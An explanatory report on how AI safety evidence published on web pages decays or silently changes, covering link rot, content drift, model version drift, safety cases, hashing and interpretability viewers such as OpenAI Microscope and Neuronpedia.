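# Provenance and Versioning of AI Safety Evidence Published on Changing Websites

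## What web-hosted safety evidence is and how it fails

Web-hosted safety evidence is information about the safety of AI systems that developers and outside evaluators publish on web pages. It includes test results, descriptions of safeguards, company policies on severe risks, and interactive tools for looking inside a model. Regulators, auditors and researchers cite these pages by their web address, much as they would cite a journal article. But unlike a journal article, which stays as it was published, a web page can be edited or taken down by its owner at any time.

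The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework includes a changelog, the company's own dated list of changes to the document. According to the entry for 8 June 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons production "to better track the threat model of concern". A reader would have to compare the June text with the March text before it to find out whether the threshold went up or down. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, tried to collect every public version of twelve developers' safety policies and companion documents like this one, and found that Anthropic had withdrawn all three earlier texts of the framework from the portal that hosts it. Anthropic's description of the change may well be accurate, but a reader who did not save a copy at the time has no way to check.

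### The pages and what people use them for

Five kinds of page come up again and again.

- A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. People cite it to show what the developer tested and what it found. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, compared the documentation of five leading models and found the most extensive safety sections in OpenAI's card for GPT-5, which covers biological risk, cybersecurity and deception, among other subjects.
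- A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. People cite these to show what a company has promised.
- An evaluation dashboard displays test results and takes in new ones as they arrive. It usually serves to show a trend, such as how fast some ability is growing.
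- A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on a shared test, and people cite it for comparisons between them.
- A viewer is an interactive web page for inspecting a model's internal components or an evaluation's results. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* gives the safety motive for looking inside: it can be hard to tell from a model's outputs alone whether it is engaging in deception. Researchers cite a viewer to show that a particular component does a particular job.

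Developers write most system cards and all safety frameworks about their own products, and archiving these documents does not make the evidence independent. Simula's outside review, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, concluded that Anthropic's card overstated how far its contents could be verified, and found similar limitations in cards from OpenAI and Google.

Some of these pages now also serve a legal function, and regulators may consult them. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework on their websites and to issue a transparency report before deploying each new model, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card can serve as this report. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the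 new text and a justification, but the law does not define the term, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Four ways the evidence fails

**The page is gone.** Link rot means that a web address no longer returns the page it once did. It affects all kinds of references, but safety demonstrations can be unusually short-lived. In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", an experimental model that brought the Golden Gate Bridge into nearly every answer. Willison (2024), a programmer, noted on his weblog that it seemed to have become unavailable about 24 hours after release. Anyone describing how the model behaved must now rely on what people recorded that day.

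Content drift occurs when a web address still works but returns different content from what somebody cited, which makes it harder to notice than link rot. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced at the same address, or under the same version label, without any new identifier. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname or a changed dash, but Meta's was substantive. In early 2025 Meta replaced version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework with another version 1.1 that omitted the words "match or" from the statement of what the framework covers. The framework therefore no longer covered models that match the existing frontier without exceeding it. Two people could quote "version 1.1" accurately and still disagree about whether it covers a given model.

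**The page was wrong from the start.** A stable address doesn't help here, and an archive preserves the mistake. Microsoft's first Frontier Governance Framework went online in February 2025 with broken text, such as "thresh" for "threshold", and Microsoft replaced the file later that month under the same label. That case is harmless, but a quiet fix makes everyone who cited the original appear to have misquoted it, which matters more when the error is in a number. Without an earlier copy, it can also be impossible to tell whether a page was wrong from the start or became wrong in a later edit. The announcement of OpenAI's *Microscope*, an early viewer for image-recognition models, gives the number of models as eight in its first sentence and as nine further down. OpenAI may have miscounted, or somebody may have updated one sentence and forgotten the other.

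**The page is intact but describes a different model from the one in use.** *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) describes a September 2025 fairness audit in which four language models decided whether to invest in startups, and how much, when the founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third from the access route that the audit had used. The fourth kept its name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. The results are still a correct record of September 2025 but a poor guide to what a customer would get in September 2026. Yet New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year.

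Facchini separates two causes. In "version drift" the name still refers to the same model, but the provider changes how it delivers the model, for instance through new safety filters or default settings. In "product drift" the provider replaces or removes the model itself. Either way the customer keeps using the same name, and nothing in the model's response shows the change.

A chain of custody, meaning a checkable link from the model that evaluators tested to the model that users receive, would rule this failure out. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) explain in *Silent Updates* why a name is rarely enough to establish that link. A family identifier such as "GPT-5" refers to a product line, whereas a snapshot identifier refers to one fixed model. A system card that gives only the family name therefore doesn't identify which model in the family was tested.

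### The layers of a page

Most of these pages have several layers that can change independently: the text the owner wrote, the data the page displays (test results or examples), the code that computes the scores and draws the charts, and the model that all of this describes.

If the owner of a dashboard fixes a bug in the scoring script, every number on the page may change even though nobody has edited the text or rerun a test. A citation that gives only the address and access date does not record which version of the script produced the cited number.

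The data layer can also mislead in a way that is harder to notice. In June 2024 OpenAI released a viewer for "features", which are patterns of activity that researchers extract from inside a model and try to interpret. Willison quoted a notice on the viewer that its examples came from the Pile, a public collection of text, and not from OpenAI's internal training data. Visitors judge what a feature responds to by reading these examples. If OpenAI had switched to another collection, the examples would have changed and visitors might have interpreted the feature differently, even though the feature and the model were the same.

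The code behind a website can also change quickly. The team behind Neuronpedia, which hosts viewers for many models, wrote that before they made the software public, its database schema and architecture were "changing significantly from week to week".

The model layer itself has several parts that can change. Abraham and Bucknall distinguish changes to the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from changes to the system around them, which includes the provider's standing instructions to the model, the classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, and the routing that decides which model answers a request. They add a surface layer, since a chatbot and the programming interface for the same model may behave differently. They argue that current governance rules mostly concern the weights, while many changes happen in the surrounding system. If a provider loosens a safety classifier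 without changing the weights, the refusal rates in its system card may no longer apply to the product.

### Provenance, snapshots and hashes

The general remedy is to keep better records. Provenance is the record of where a piece of evidence came from, who made it, what data and code they used, and how it has changed. A snapshot is a fixed copy of a page, file or model at one time. Having a page snapshot doesn't guarantee having a model snapshot, so it helps to specify which one is meant.

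A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and it changes if any byte of the file changes. Two files with the same hash are, for all practical purposes, identical. Comparing hashes does not show what changed or whether the change matters, and it is not evidence that the contents of either file are true.

A web page's hash can change even when its safety content does not. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that monitors companies' web pages, recorded different hashes for OpenAI's GPT-5 system card page on 5 September 2026 (beginning 5e2a895f) and 7 September (beginning 2ad15537). Someone with only the hashes might suspect that OpenAI had revised its safety findings. But the text from the two dates differs only in the "Keep reading" links, where newer OpenAI posts had replaced older ones, and the passage on biological harm is the same in both. ConductAtlas rated the change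 as low in severity, but began its summary by stating that OpenAI "removed a reference to a security incident article", which makes the turnover in a list of recent posts sound like an editorial decision.

Two lessons are to keep the snapshot with the hash and to hash only the relevant content, so that a change in the navigation links does not trigger an alert. Zhu stored each safety framework as the developer had published it, with a plain-text extract, a hash, and a note of the file's source.

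A changelog can explain why something changed, which a hash cannot, but it is the owner's own account, so readers need the old and new snapshots to check it. Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog but lacks the snapshots.

None of these records establishes that a test took place as described. That would call for an attestation, a signed statement, checkable by others, that particular code ran on particular inputs and produced a particular output. An attestation could connect a score on a dashboard to the script and test questions behind it, but it would not show whether the questions were any good.

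### Where the evidence goes: safety cases

Much of this evidence is meant for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The practice comes from industries where failures kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes the safety case as a "through-life document", which engineers begin at the start of development and maintain until they decommission the system. The evidence cited in a safety case therefore has to last for the system's whole life.

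*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual structure of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a set of test results. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

In an invented example, the claim is that a certain model, as customers receive it, cannot break into a company's network without expert help. The argument is that a model which fails at the simpler steps of an intrusion, even when skilled testers do their best to draw the ability out, will also fail at the whole intrusion. The evidence is a table in the developer's system card showing no successes in 40 attempts.

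If the card disappears, the claim loses its supporting evidence. If the developer changes the figure to three successes, the argument no longer follows, and whoever wrote the safety case may never hear about it. If the zero came from a faulty scoring script, the case was already unsound when it was signed. And if the developer has retrained the model since, the table is still correct, but the argument's unstated premise that the tested model is the one in use is now false. Lee and colleagues regard this last problem as a basic difference from older engineering. A company that builds on another company's model cannot freeze the configuration it assessed, because the supplier may update the model without notice.

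### The case for pages that change

Safety evidence need not appear only in fixed documents, because pages that change can be corrected quickly. ConductAtlas shows that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 is dated 23 April 2026. A separate comparison by ConductAtlas (2026) includes a note on the card that OpenAI updated it on 24 April with more information about safeguards. Readers got the fuller account within a day and could see from the note when OpenAI added it.

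Documents can also fail by staying the same, because a model card that nobody revises becomes more misleading as the model changes. Mamirov and colleagues complain that major capability updates and safety interventions rarely lead to matching updates in the documentation, and that versioning is "ad hoc or entirely absent".

Interactive pages also let outsiders check claims that they would have to take on trust from a printed figure. OpenAI made every neuron in Microscope linkable for this reason. If a researcher claims that one neuron detects cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector, colleagues can open all three neurons and check. OpenAI reported that the tool cut the time for exploring neurons from minutes to seconds. It also reported a gain in provenance, because the links removed confusion over which of five versions of a model somebody meant.

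Keeping a website stable can also delay improvements. Neuronpedia's developers put most major changes on hold to prepare their code for release, so researchers waited longer for new functions.

Still, few of these benefits require the old version to disappear. OpenAI could add to the GPT-5.5 card on 24 April and keep the 23 April text available beside it with almost no effort. Keeping an old viewer working is harder, because somebody must preserve its data and code, and sometimes the model as well. Rebuilding its contents can also take a lot of computing. OpenAI estimated that visualising neural networks systematically takes hundreds of GPU hours.

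## How often web references die or change

The broadest recent count of vanished web pages is the Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024). The researchers drew roughly 91,000 pages for each year from 2013 to 2023 from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that regularly copies large parts of the web. They then tried these nearly one million addresses, all of which had once worked, between October and early November 2023.

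A quarter of the pages were gone, including 38% of those from 2013 and 8% of those from 2023, most of which were only about half a year old. Age does not explain all of the loss, since a larger share of pages was missing from 2019 (32%) than from 2017 (26%). About two thirds of the missing pages had been on sites that still worked, and the rest on sites that had disappeared entirely.

These figures are conservative because Pew counted a page as dead only if its domain no longer existed or its server returned one of nine error codes. Pew counted doubtful cases as alive, including "soft 404s", where the visitor sees a message that the content is missing but the server returns a success code. The study did not examine changes to page content.

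Pew also tested the links on pages that were still up in spring 2023. It found at least one dead link on 23% of news pages, on 21% of government pages, and in the references of 54% of English Wikipedia pages. Of the individual links, 5% were dead on news pages, 6% on government pages and 11% in Wikipedia references. Pew followed only half of the outside links on the news pages and a tenth of the links on the government pages, so a full check would have found more pages with a dead link.

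Social media posts disappear faster. Of nearly five million tweets from March and April 2023, 18% were no longer public by mid-June. About 6% disappeared and later came back, so one failed visit does not prove that content is permanently gone.

### References in research papers and court opinions

A dead citation matters more than other dead links because someone relied on the page to support a claim. *Scholarly Context Not Found* (Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2014) extracted just over a million references to ordinary web resources, such as project sites, software and blogs, from more than 3.5 million research articles published between 1997 and 2012. It excluded links to journal articles, which have permanent identifiers and archives of their own.

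Two of the researchers, Klein and Van de Sompel, later summarised the results for a general audience in *Reference rot in web-based scholarly communication and link decoration* (2015). They reported that link rot in articles from 2012 was 13% for the preprint repository arXiv, 22% for the publisher Elsevier and 14% for the biomedical archive PubMed Central. In articles from 2005, it was 18%, 41% and 36% respectively.

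The study is best known for finding that one in five articles in science, technology and medicine suffers from "reference rot", which covers both link rot and content drift. An article counted as affected if at least one of its web references was dead, or if no web archive held a snapshot of the page from within 14 days of the article's publication. The finding therefore reflects how often a reader can recover what the author saw, and a page that never changed still counts as rotten if nobody archived it at the right time. About three quarters of the references lacked a snapshot from within that window, so the second condition accounted for much of the reported rot.

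The one-in-five figure is also easy to misquote. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) reports it as a share of links, but it is a share of articles, many of which contain no web references. Among articles with at least one web reference, the share was seven in ten.

Klein and colleagues relied on automatic checks. Legal citations allow a better test, because a footnote usually makes clear what the linked page should contain. Zittrain, Albert and Lessig (2014), in *Perma*, collected all 555 links in United States Supreme Court opinions since 1996. A script found that 353 of them (64%) still returned a page. Research assistants then compared those pages with the footnotes and found that only 277 still had the cited material. So about half of the links had failed, but checking only for error codes would have put the figure at 36%.

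The same researchers reported worse results for three Harvard law journals, where only 27% to 34% of the links they checked by hand led to the cited material. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers drew a separate sample for each type of server response, which gave failed links too much weight. For the *Harvard Law Review*, they opened 350 links that had returned a page and about 580 that had not, although roughly two thirds of the journal's links had returned a page. Multiplying the share of links that loaded by the share of loaded pages with the right content gives 38% to 45% intact across the three journals.

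Most of the hidden failures were dead links. Sites had redirected old addresses to their home page or shown an error message that the server reported as a success. In 2001, for instance, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia moved its documents from a United Nations site to its own domain, and every old document link then led to the new home page. Only 5 of the 353 Supreme Court pages were recognisably the right page with updated content.

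One of those updates involved a page on the Corporation for Public Broadcasting's website, which the Court had cited in 2009 for the number of the corporation's stations. The number on the page later differed from the one in the opinion, and the page had no date, so a reader could not tell whether the Court had copied the number wrongly or the website had changed it.

### Measuring content drift

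To measure drift, researchers need a copy of the page as the author saw it, the page as it stands now, and a rule for how much difference counts as drift. The old copy is usually the hardest to get.

In *Scholarly Context Adrift* (2016), Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues went back to the million references from the 2014 study. For each, they searched 19 web archives for the last snapshot before the citing article was published and the first one after. If the text of the two snapshots matched perfectly on four similarity measures, they assumed that the citing author had seen the same text. They found matching snapshots for only about 30% of the references. In August 2015 they fetched the live pages for this group and found that 21% no longer returned any content. They compared the text of most of the others, about 241,000 pages, and found that 76% had changed.

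That test is so strict that OpenAI's GPT-5 system card page would have failed it in September 2026, when only the "Keep reading" links changed. Jones and colleagues therefore also tried a looser rule, which accepted any page with an average similarity score above 80 out of 100. By that rule, about 60% to 70% of the pages cited in 2012 articles were still online and similar enough to pass.

A page can score high even if its meaning has changed. In the researchers' examples, "cats eat birds" scores 91.8 against "birds eat cats" and would pass, while "birds eat cake" scores 77.5 and would fail. Two of the four measures compare only which characters occur in each text, and any two long pages in English will share nearly all of their characters. A third, cosine similarity, compares the important words but not their order. The fourth, Simhash, is sensitive to order. It computes a fingerprint for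 each text and, unlike an ordinary hash, gives similar texts similar fingerprints.

The score would hardly move if a developer changed "no successes in 40 attempts" to "three successes in 40 attempts" in a long system card, or for the two words that Meta dropped from its framework. For safety evidence, the strict rule flags too many changes, and the loose rule misses the edits that matter most. The method also excludes pages that changed between the two snapshots around publication, which removes the most volatile ones. An evaluation dashboard that adds new results every week would probably have been left out of the sample.

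Human reviewers can judge whether a change to a page affects the citation. *What the ephemerality of the Web means for your hyperlinks* (Bowers, Stanton and Zittrain, CJR) examined links in *New York Times* articles from 1996 to mid-2019 and found that a quarter of the links to specific pages were dead. Reviewers then checked 4,500 links that still worked, and 13% no longer led to the information the article had relied on. The share was 4% for articles from 2019 and 25% for those from 2009. One 2008 article linked to a New York City Council member's page, but the address now shows whoever holds the seat.

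The 13% and 76% figures are both called content drift, but they measure different things. The 13% figure is closer to what an auditor would want to know, but producing it requires people to read each page and know why it was originally cited.

Readers have an even harder time than researchers detecting changed pages. A changed page loads normally, without the error message a dead link produces, and readers have nothing to compare it with. Automatic link checkers also miss these changes, because the server reports success whether or not the content has changed.

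### Links to code and data

Safety evaluations also depend on scoring scripts and test questions, which are often kept in online repositories. For *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) opened the links to code and data in 1,487 papers from four leading software engineering conferences. They found that 9.4% of the links were dead, ranging from 29.8% for papers from 2017 to 4.8% for papers from 2022.

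The type of host made a large difference:

| Where the researchers had put the material | Dead links |
|---|---|
| Temporary drives, such as Dropbox and Google Drive | 32.6% |
| Personal homepages | 11.8% |
| Archiving platforms, such as Zenodo | 7.1% |
| GitHub | 6.4% |

Part of the apparent ageing may be a change in researchers' habits. The rate drops from 22.6% for 2018 papers to 5.2% for 2019 papers, a sharper change than steady decay would produce. Over the six years, the share of researchers who used personal or institutional sites and temporary drives fell from 55.6% to 19.7%.

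GitHub links survive slightly more often than Zenodo links in the table, but the content behind a working link can change. Researchers had updated more than half of the GitHub repositories after the conference where they presented the paper. A plain GitHub link opens the newest version, while a Zenodo link opens the original with a notice that a newer one exists. The Zenodo link is therefore better for rerunning an evaluation exactly.

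Datasets can also change or disappear. *From Bugs to Benchmarks* (2025), a survey of collections of software defects, found that 76.2% were still available and had not been updated since publication. Others had gained or lost entries, and a few had disappeared for reasons such as an expired short link or an accidental deletion.

In *Position*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) examined papers from five leading machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. They used a language model to pick out the address most likely to hold each paper's code, then a script to try to download the repository. Their results for every conference and year add up to 10,995 failures in 42,181 attempts, or 26%.

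This rate includes failures other than link rot. The language model sometimes picked a link that had never led to the paper's code, although the researchers say that most failures came from addresses they could not reach. Link rot should also affect older papers more, but papers from 2025 had the highest failure rate, at 30%, compared with 22% for papers from 2023. Some authors may have printed an address and never put the code there. Nearly a fifth of the repositories that did download contained neither training nor test code.

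Studies like this also depend on reading the addresses correctly. *URL Extraction from Scholarly Documents* (Obadage, Salsabil and colleagues, 2026) tested extraction methods against 2,338 addresses collected by hand from 200 papers. Converting a PDF to text can split an address across two lines or miss links stored separately from the visible text. A split address looks dead even if the real one works, while a missed address is never counted, so the two errors can bias a result in opposite directions.

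### From one link to twenty

Pew found that 8% of the newest pages it studied were dead. If a safety case cites 20 web pages, and each independently has an 8% chance of being dead when an auditor opens it, the chance that at least one is dead is about 81% (1 − 0.92²⁰). On average the auditor would find 1.6 dead links, though the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, may have saved some of the pages.

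Links are unlikely to die independently when many share a host. In the extreme case, all 20 pages sit on one site and can only disappear together. The auditor then has just an 8% chance of finding a dead link, but would lose all 20 pages if that happened, so the average loss is still 1.6 pages.

Pew's data suggest that dead links cluster on certain pages. The typical news page in its sample had 20 outside links, and Pew tested about half of them. If each of 10 links independently had a 5% chance of being dead, about 40% of pages would have at least one dead link, but Pew found one on 23%.

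Whether clustering helps depends on how the safety case uses its sources. If the argument needs all 20 pages, clustering makes it more likely that they all survive. If some pages are backups for others, clustering makes it more likely that a page and its backup are lost together. Two independent copies with an 8% risk each have a 0.64% chance of both being dead, but for two copies on the same site that chance could be almost 8%.

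Researchers are putting more of their material in the same few places. Cao, Dodge and colleagues studied 1.06 million arXiv papers from 2011 to 2021 in *The Rise of Open Science* (2023). In computer science, the number of links to methods on GitHub rose from 12 in 2011 to 19,718 in 2021. Links to popular sites were more likely to work, so using these sites makes sense for each researcher. But many papers would lose their supporting material at once if a big host shut down, as Papers with Code did.

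### Applying the figures to AI safety pages

None of these samples singled out AI safety pages, and the rates for those pages may differ. More than a third of Pew's losses came from whole sites that had disappeared. A large AI developer's website is unlikely to disappear soon, so link rot may be rarer there. Content drift may well be more common, since developers keep revising their cards and frameworks. Zhu's nine silently replaced files are examples of drift in safety policies, but they don't provide a rate for dashboards or viewers.

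Interactive pages also need tests that check more than text and status codes. Jones and colleagues compared only text, so they would have missed a redrawn chart if the words around it stayed the same. An interactive viewer can return a success code but fail to load any of its data.

A page's own history is probably a better guide than these averages. Klein and colleagues cite earlier research which found that pages tend to keep changing at the same rate as before. Safety case authors could spend a few months saving weekly copies of the pages they plan to cite, then treat the ones that keep changing as the most likely to change again.

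## Interpretability viewers from OpenAI Microscope to Neuronpedia

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a neural network do. They publish much of their evidence in viewers, which give each part its own page. These pages can fail in more ways than a system card can, because their contents depend on several files that different organisations may hold.

### What a feature page contains

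A neuron is a unit in a neural network that produces one number, its activation, for each input. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014, a neuron adds up the outputs of the previous layer, giving some more weight than others, and replaces any negative total with zero. If a neuron's activation is high for pictures of curved edges and low for everything else, researchers call it a curve detector.

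Many neurons have no such tidy description. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore also look for features that combine many neurons. In language models they often use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few features:

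x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the model and b is a constant. Each d is a fixed direction representing one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current word. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce x accurately while keeping nearly all the f values at zero. A feature's index is only its position in the list, so if someone retrains the autoencoder from a different random start, the new feature 12 will usually be unrelated to the old one.

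To make a feature page, someone runs the model on a large collection of text and saves the passages where the feature is most active. A language model then reads those passages and writes a short label. The saved passages are a tiny sample of the collection. For *GLUScope*, a neuron viewer, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran a model on 45,734 texts and kept the 16 strongest examples for each type of activation they recorded.

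The strongest examples can also mislead, because a neuron may respond to one thing at full strength and to something else at half strength. To guard against this, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) divided each feature's range of activation into ten equal bands and drew random examples from every band. Readers can't make the same check on a page that shows only the top examples.

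### OpenAI Microscope and the Circuits articles

OpenAI launched Microscope, its viewer for image-recognition models, in April 2020. According to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Microscope To Better Understand Neural Networks*, OpenAI said on the site that Microscope's main value was "providing persistent, shared artefacts" for comparing models over the long term.

Each page paired a location in a model with a technique for examining it. One technique showed the training images that activated a neuron most. Another, feature visualisation, generated an image that activated the neuron strongly. Synced (2020) describes a third, synthetic tuning, which plotted the neuron's response to artificial test patterns. Training images show how a neuron behaves in practice, but a neuron that seems to detect wheels might be responding to the road beneath them. A synthesised image is better evidence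 of cause, because its features are there only because they raised the activation.

Microscope supported Circuits, a series of articles in Distill, an online journal for interactive writing about machine learning. Olah and colleagues opened the series in March 2020 with *Zoom In*, which argued that neurons connect into circuits that people can read as small algorithms. Readers of the series could click on a neuron to see the 50 neurons in the previous layer most strongly connected to it, which made it harder for the researchers to show only flattering examples.

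OpenAI advertised Microscope with a car detector, neuron 4c:447, that also appears in *Zoom In*. A PDF copy of the article on a Princeton University site still contains the links for that neuron and for the wheel and window detectors that feed it. The links lead to "weight explorer" pages on Google's cloud storage. The evidence for one claim about cars was therefore spread across Distill, Google's storage and OpenAI's site. The article has a DOI, a permanent identifier that a publisher can redirect if the page moves, but the weight explorers have only ordinary web addresses. The PDF preserves the article's text, pictures and link addresses, but not the explorers.

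The software behind Microscope also changed less than a year after the launch. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes in its credits the "difficult technical challenges" of moving Microscope to a different backend while adding CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images with text.

In its launch post, OpenAI did not commit to keeping the site running for any set period. A neuron page that fails to load today would not prove that OpenAI had closed Microscope or show when it did. Websites can disappear and come back, as some of the tweets that Pew tracked did. Dating a closure would require a page snapshot from the last day the neuron data loaded, another from the first day it did not, and repeated failures after that. The snapshots would have to include the images, because an archive can save the frame of an interactive page without its data.

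If Microscope did disappear, researchers could rebuild much of it. The models are public, as is Lucid, the software library that generated the visualisations. Hugging Face already hosts an independent viewer for InceptionV1. Its page *conv2d0 · Channel 0* has places for a synthesised image and the ten training images that activate the neuron most. But a rebuilt viewer does not repair old links. This one also has its own naming scheme, in which the first neuron is "conv2d0_0000". A reader with a Microscope link would need to know which model, layer and neuron it pointed to, and then look for the equivalent in the new viewer.

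### Distill's hiatus

In July 2021 the editors of Distill (2021) announced a one-year break, which they said might become indefinite. The journal's home page now describes the break as indefinite. The editors were volunteers who had sometimes spent more than 50 hours improving a single article, and several had burned out. They preferred to preserve the journal as it was rather than continue it with weaker editing.

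For a volunteer journal, Distill had prepared rather well to preserve its articles. Its *Information for Archivists & Librarians* states that the Internet Archive holds copies of the articles, and that any library may make more without asking because they carry a Creative Commons licence. The editors also intended to look into joining LOCKSS, a network in which libraries keep copies of one another's journals. The source text of the articles is on GitHub, where readers can report mistakes.

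None of this necessarily covers the pages on other sites that the articles link to. The editors also recommended that in future most authors publish such articles on their own one-off websites. That saves the editors' time, but each author then has to keep a site online. Liu and colleagues found that links to personal homepages break more often than links to archiving platforms.

### OpenAI's viewers for language models

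In May 2023 OpenAI released a viewer for the neurons of GPT-2, with labels written by GPT-4, a much newer language model. OpenAI also converted the labels into lists of numbers, grouped those that were close together, and asked GPT-4 to name each group. Because the group names were based on the labels, if GPT-4 misread a neuron's examples, the mistake could carry over into the group's name.

OpenAI put the code on GitHub and the neuron data on Microsoft's Azure cloud. One researcher who tried to trace how OpenAI had produced the data reported that the code kept referring back to the Azure server and that the demonstration notebooks did not work. Because the data is stored separately, someone could save the whole GitHub repository and still lose the evidence if OpenAI closed the Azure store.

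OpenAI's viewer for GPT-4 features followed in June 2024. Willison quoted its notice that only 65,536 features were available. He found that feature 5140 appeared to respond to passages about divine approval, patients listing their medicines for a doctor, and reports to the Admiralty. Because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's weights, outsiders could not run new sentences through the model to find out what these passages had in common. If the viewer disappeared, only OpenAI could rebuild it, whereas anyone with enough computing time could rebuild a viewer for GPT-2 or InceptionV1.

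In Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration that lasted about a day in May 2024, Anthropic turned up the strength of a feature that it associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. If the model then talks about the bridge constantly, this is better evidence for the label than a list of passages, because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes. When Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, the model's first suggestion was "Golden Gate". It also gave him a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels that included pouring warm chocolate over the bridge. Nobody outside Anthropic can now test whether the feature also made the model talk more about other bridges.

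### Neuronpedia and circuit tracing

Neuronpedia, now a shared host for many of these pages, began partly as a way to preserve older data. According to Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, it started in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, the smallest version of that model. It used OpenAI's data and code and data from Neuroscope, an earlier viewer by the researcher Neel Nanda. Gerstner and Schütze complain that nobody updates Neuroscope to cover newer models. That is a drawback for new research, but old citations are easier to check when the viewer doesn't change.

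At first Neuronpedia was also a game in which players wrote labels for neurons. Players submitted more than 10,000 labels, and language models scored half of them higher than GPT-4's. The label on a feature page is therefore one of several possible labels, and a better one may replace it.

In March 2025 Lin released Neuronpedia's code and more than four terabytes of its data. The data covered 11 models, over 60 million features and similar components, and over 50 million labels. Anyone can now run a private copy or change the software. If the main site closed, a group with both the code and the data could restore most of it.

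Open-sourcing protects the site's contents better than it protects citations to them. A restored copy would have a new address, so existing links would still break. Lin described the release as containing all current public data, which would not help a reader who needs the label a page carried a year earlier. Two copies with the same layout could also show different labels for the same feature, since each operator can load different data or skip updates. Lin promised to take more care over database changes because other people would be running their own copies. He thought the biggest risk was that the code was not documented or organised well enough for others to use.

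Two months later Anthropic released tools for circuit tracing, with an interactive front end on Neuronpedia. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes how they draw an "attribution graph", a diagram of the features that influenced one another on the way to a particular output. Anthropic says the graphs only partly reveal the steps a model took. The tools work on models with public weights, such as Google's Gemma-2-2b, so outsiders can test a graph by changing the strength of a feature and seeing how the output changes.

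Anyone can generate a graph, annotate it and share the link, so the link alone gives little idea of how much work went into the graph. Anthropic published some graphs that it had not yet analysed, to invite others to study them. Citing one of these in a safety case as "Anthropic's circuit analysis" would credit Anthropic with an analysis it had not done. A citation should therefore record who made the graph, who wrote the annotations, and the prompt and settings used.

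The method for producing graphs can also change. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced a new kind of graph that includes attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words in the text. The graphs in Anthropic's original release left out attention features. A reader who compares an old graph with a new one may see extra steps that were always in the model but missing from the old graph.

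The same post released a viewer for a small OpenAI model trained on Python code, with the warning that the work "has not yet been fully validated". More viewers should have a warning like this. But someone who follows a link straight to one of the model's neurons may never see the post, so the warning needs to be on every page it applies to.

### Citing one feature so that others can find it

One of the features that OpenAI released for GPT-2 small has the short name 3-MLP-OAI:25503. The 20 passages stored with it all centred on the word "love", and GPT-4 labelled it accordingly. But when someone edited one of the passages, the feature also responded to "hate" and not to "like". GPT-4's label therefore described the feature poorly, although it was a reasonable summary of the 20 passages.

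In the short name, "3" is the layer, "MLP" is the part of the layer that contains the neurons, "OAI" is OpenAI, which trained the autoencoder, and 25503 is the index. The name omits other information a reader would need, including the model, the exact release of the autoencoder, and everything about the text and the label.

| What to record | For this feature | What happens if it changes |
|---|---|---|
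| Model weights | GPT-2 small, with a hash of the file | The feature may respond to different text, or to none |
| Layer and position | MLP of layer 3, counting from 0 | The index leads to an unrelated feature |
| Autoencoder release | OpenAI's autoencoder for that layer, with a hash | The index leads to an unrelated feature |
| Feature index | 25503 | One wrong digit opens another feature's page, with no error |
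| Text dataset | The collection that supplied the 20 passages | Other passages appear, and readers may see another pattern |
| Label | The full wording, with the date | Readers can't tell which description the author relied on |
| Labelling model | GPT-4, with the version and the prompt | The same passages may get a different label |

A mistake in any of the first four rows can send the reader to the wrong feature, and the page will usually look normal. Neuronpedia numbers the 12 layers of GPT-2 small from 0 to 11, so a reader who counts from 1 will open the wrong layer.

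Model names can also hide differences, because many companies release a base model and a version further trained for conversation under nearly the same name. Lin and colleagues describe a community tool that shows the same feature from two such versions of Google's Gemma 3 side by side, since people can't assume that it behaves identically in both.

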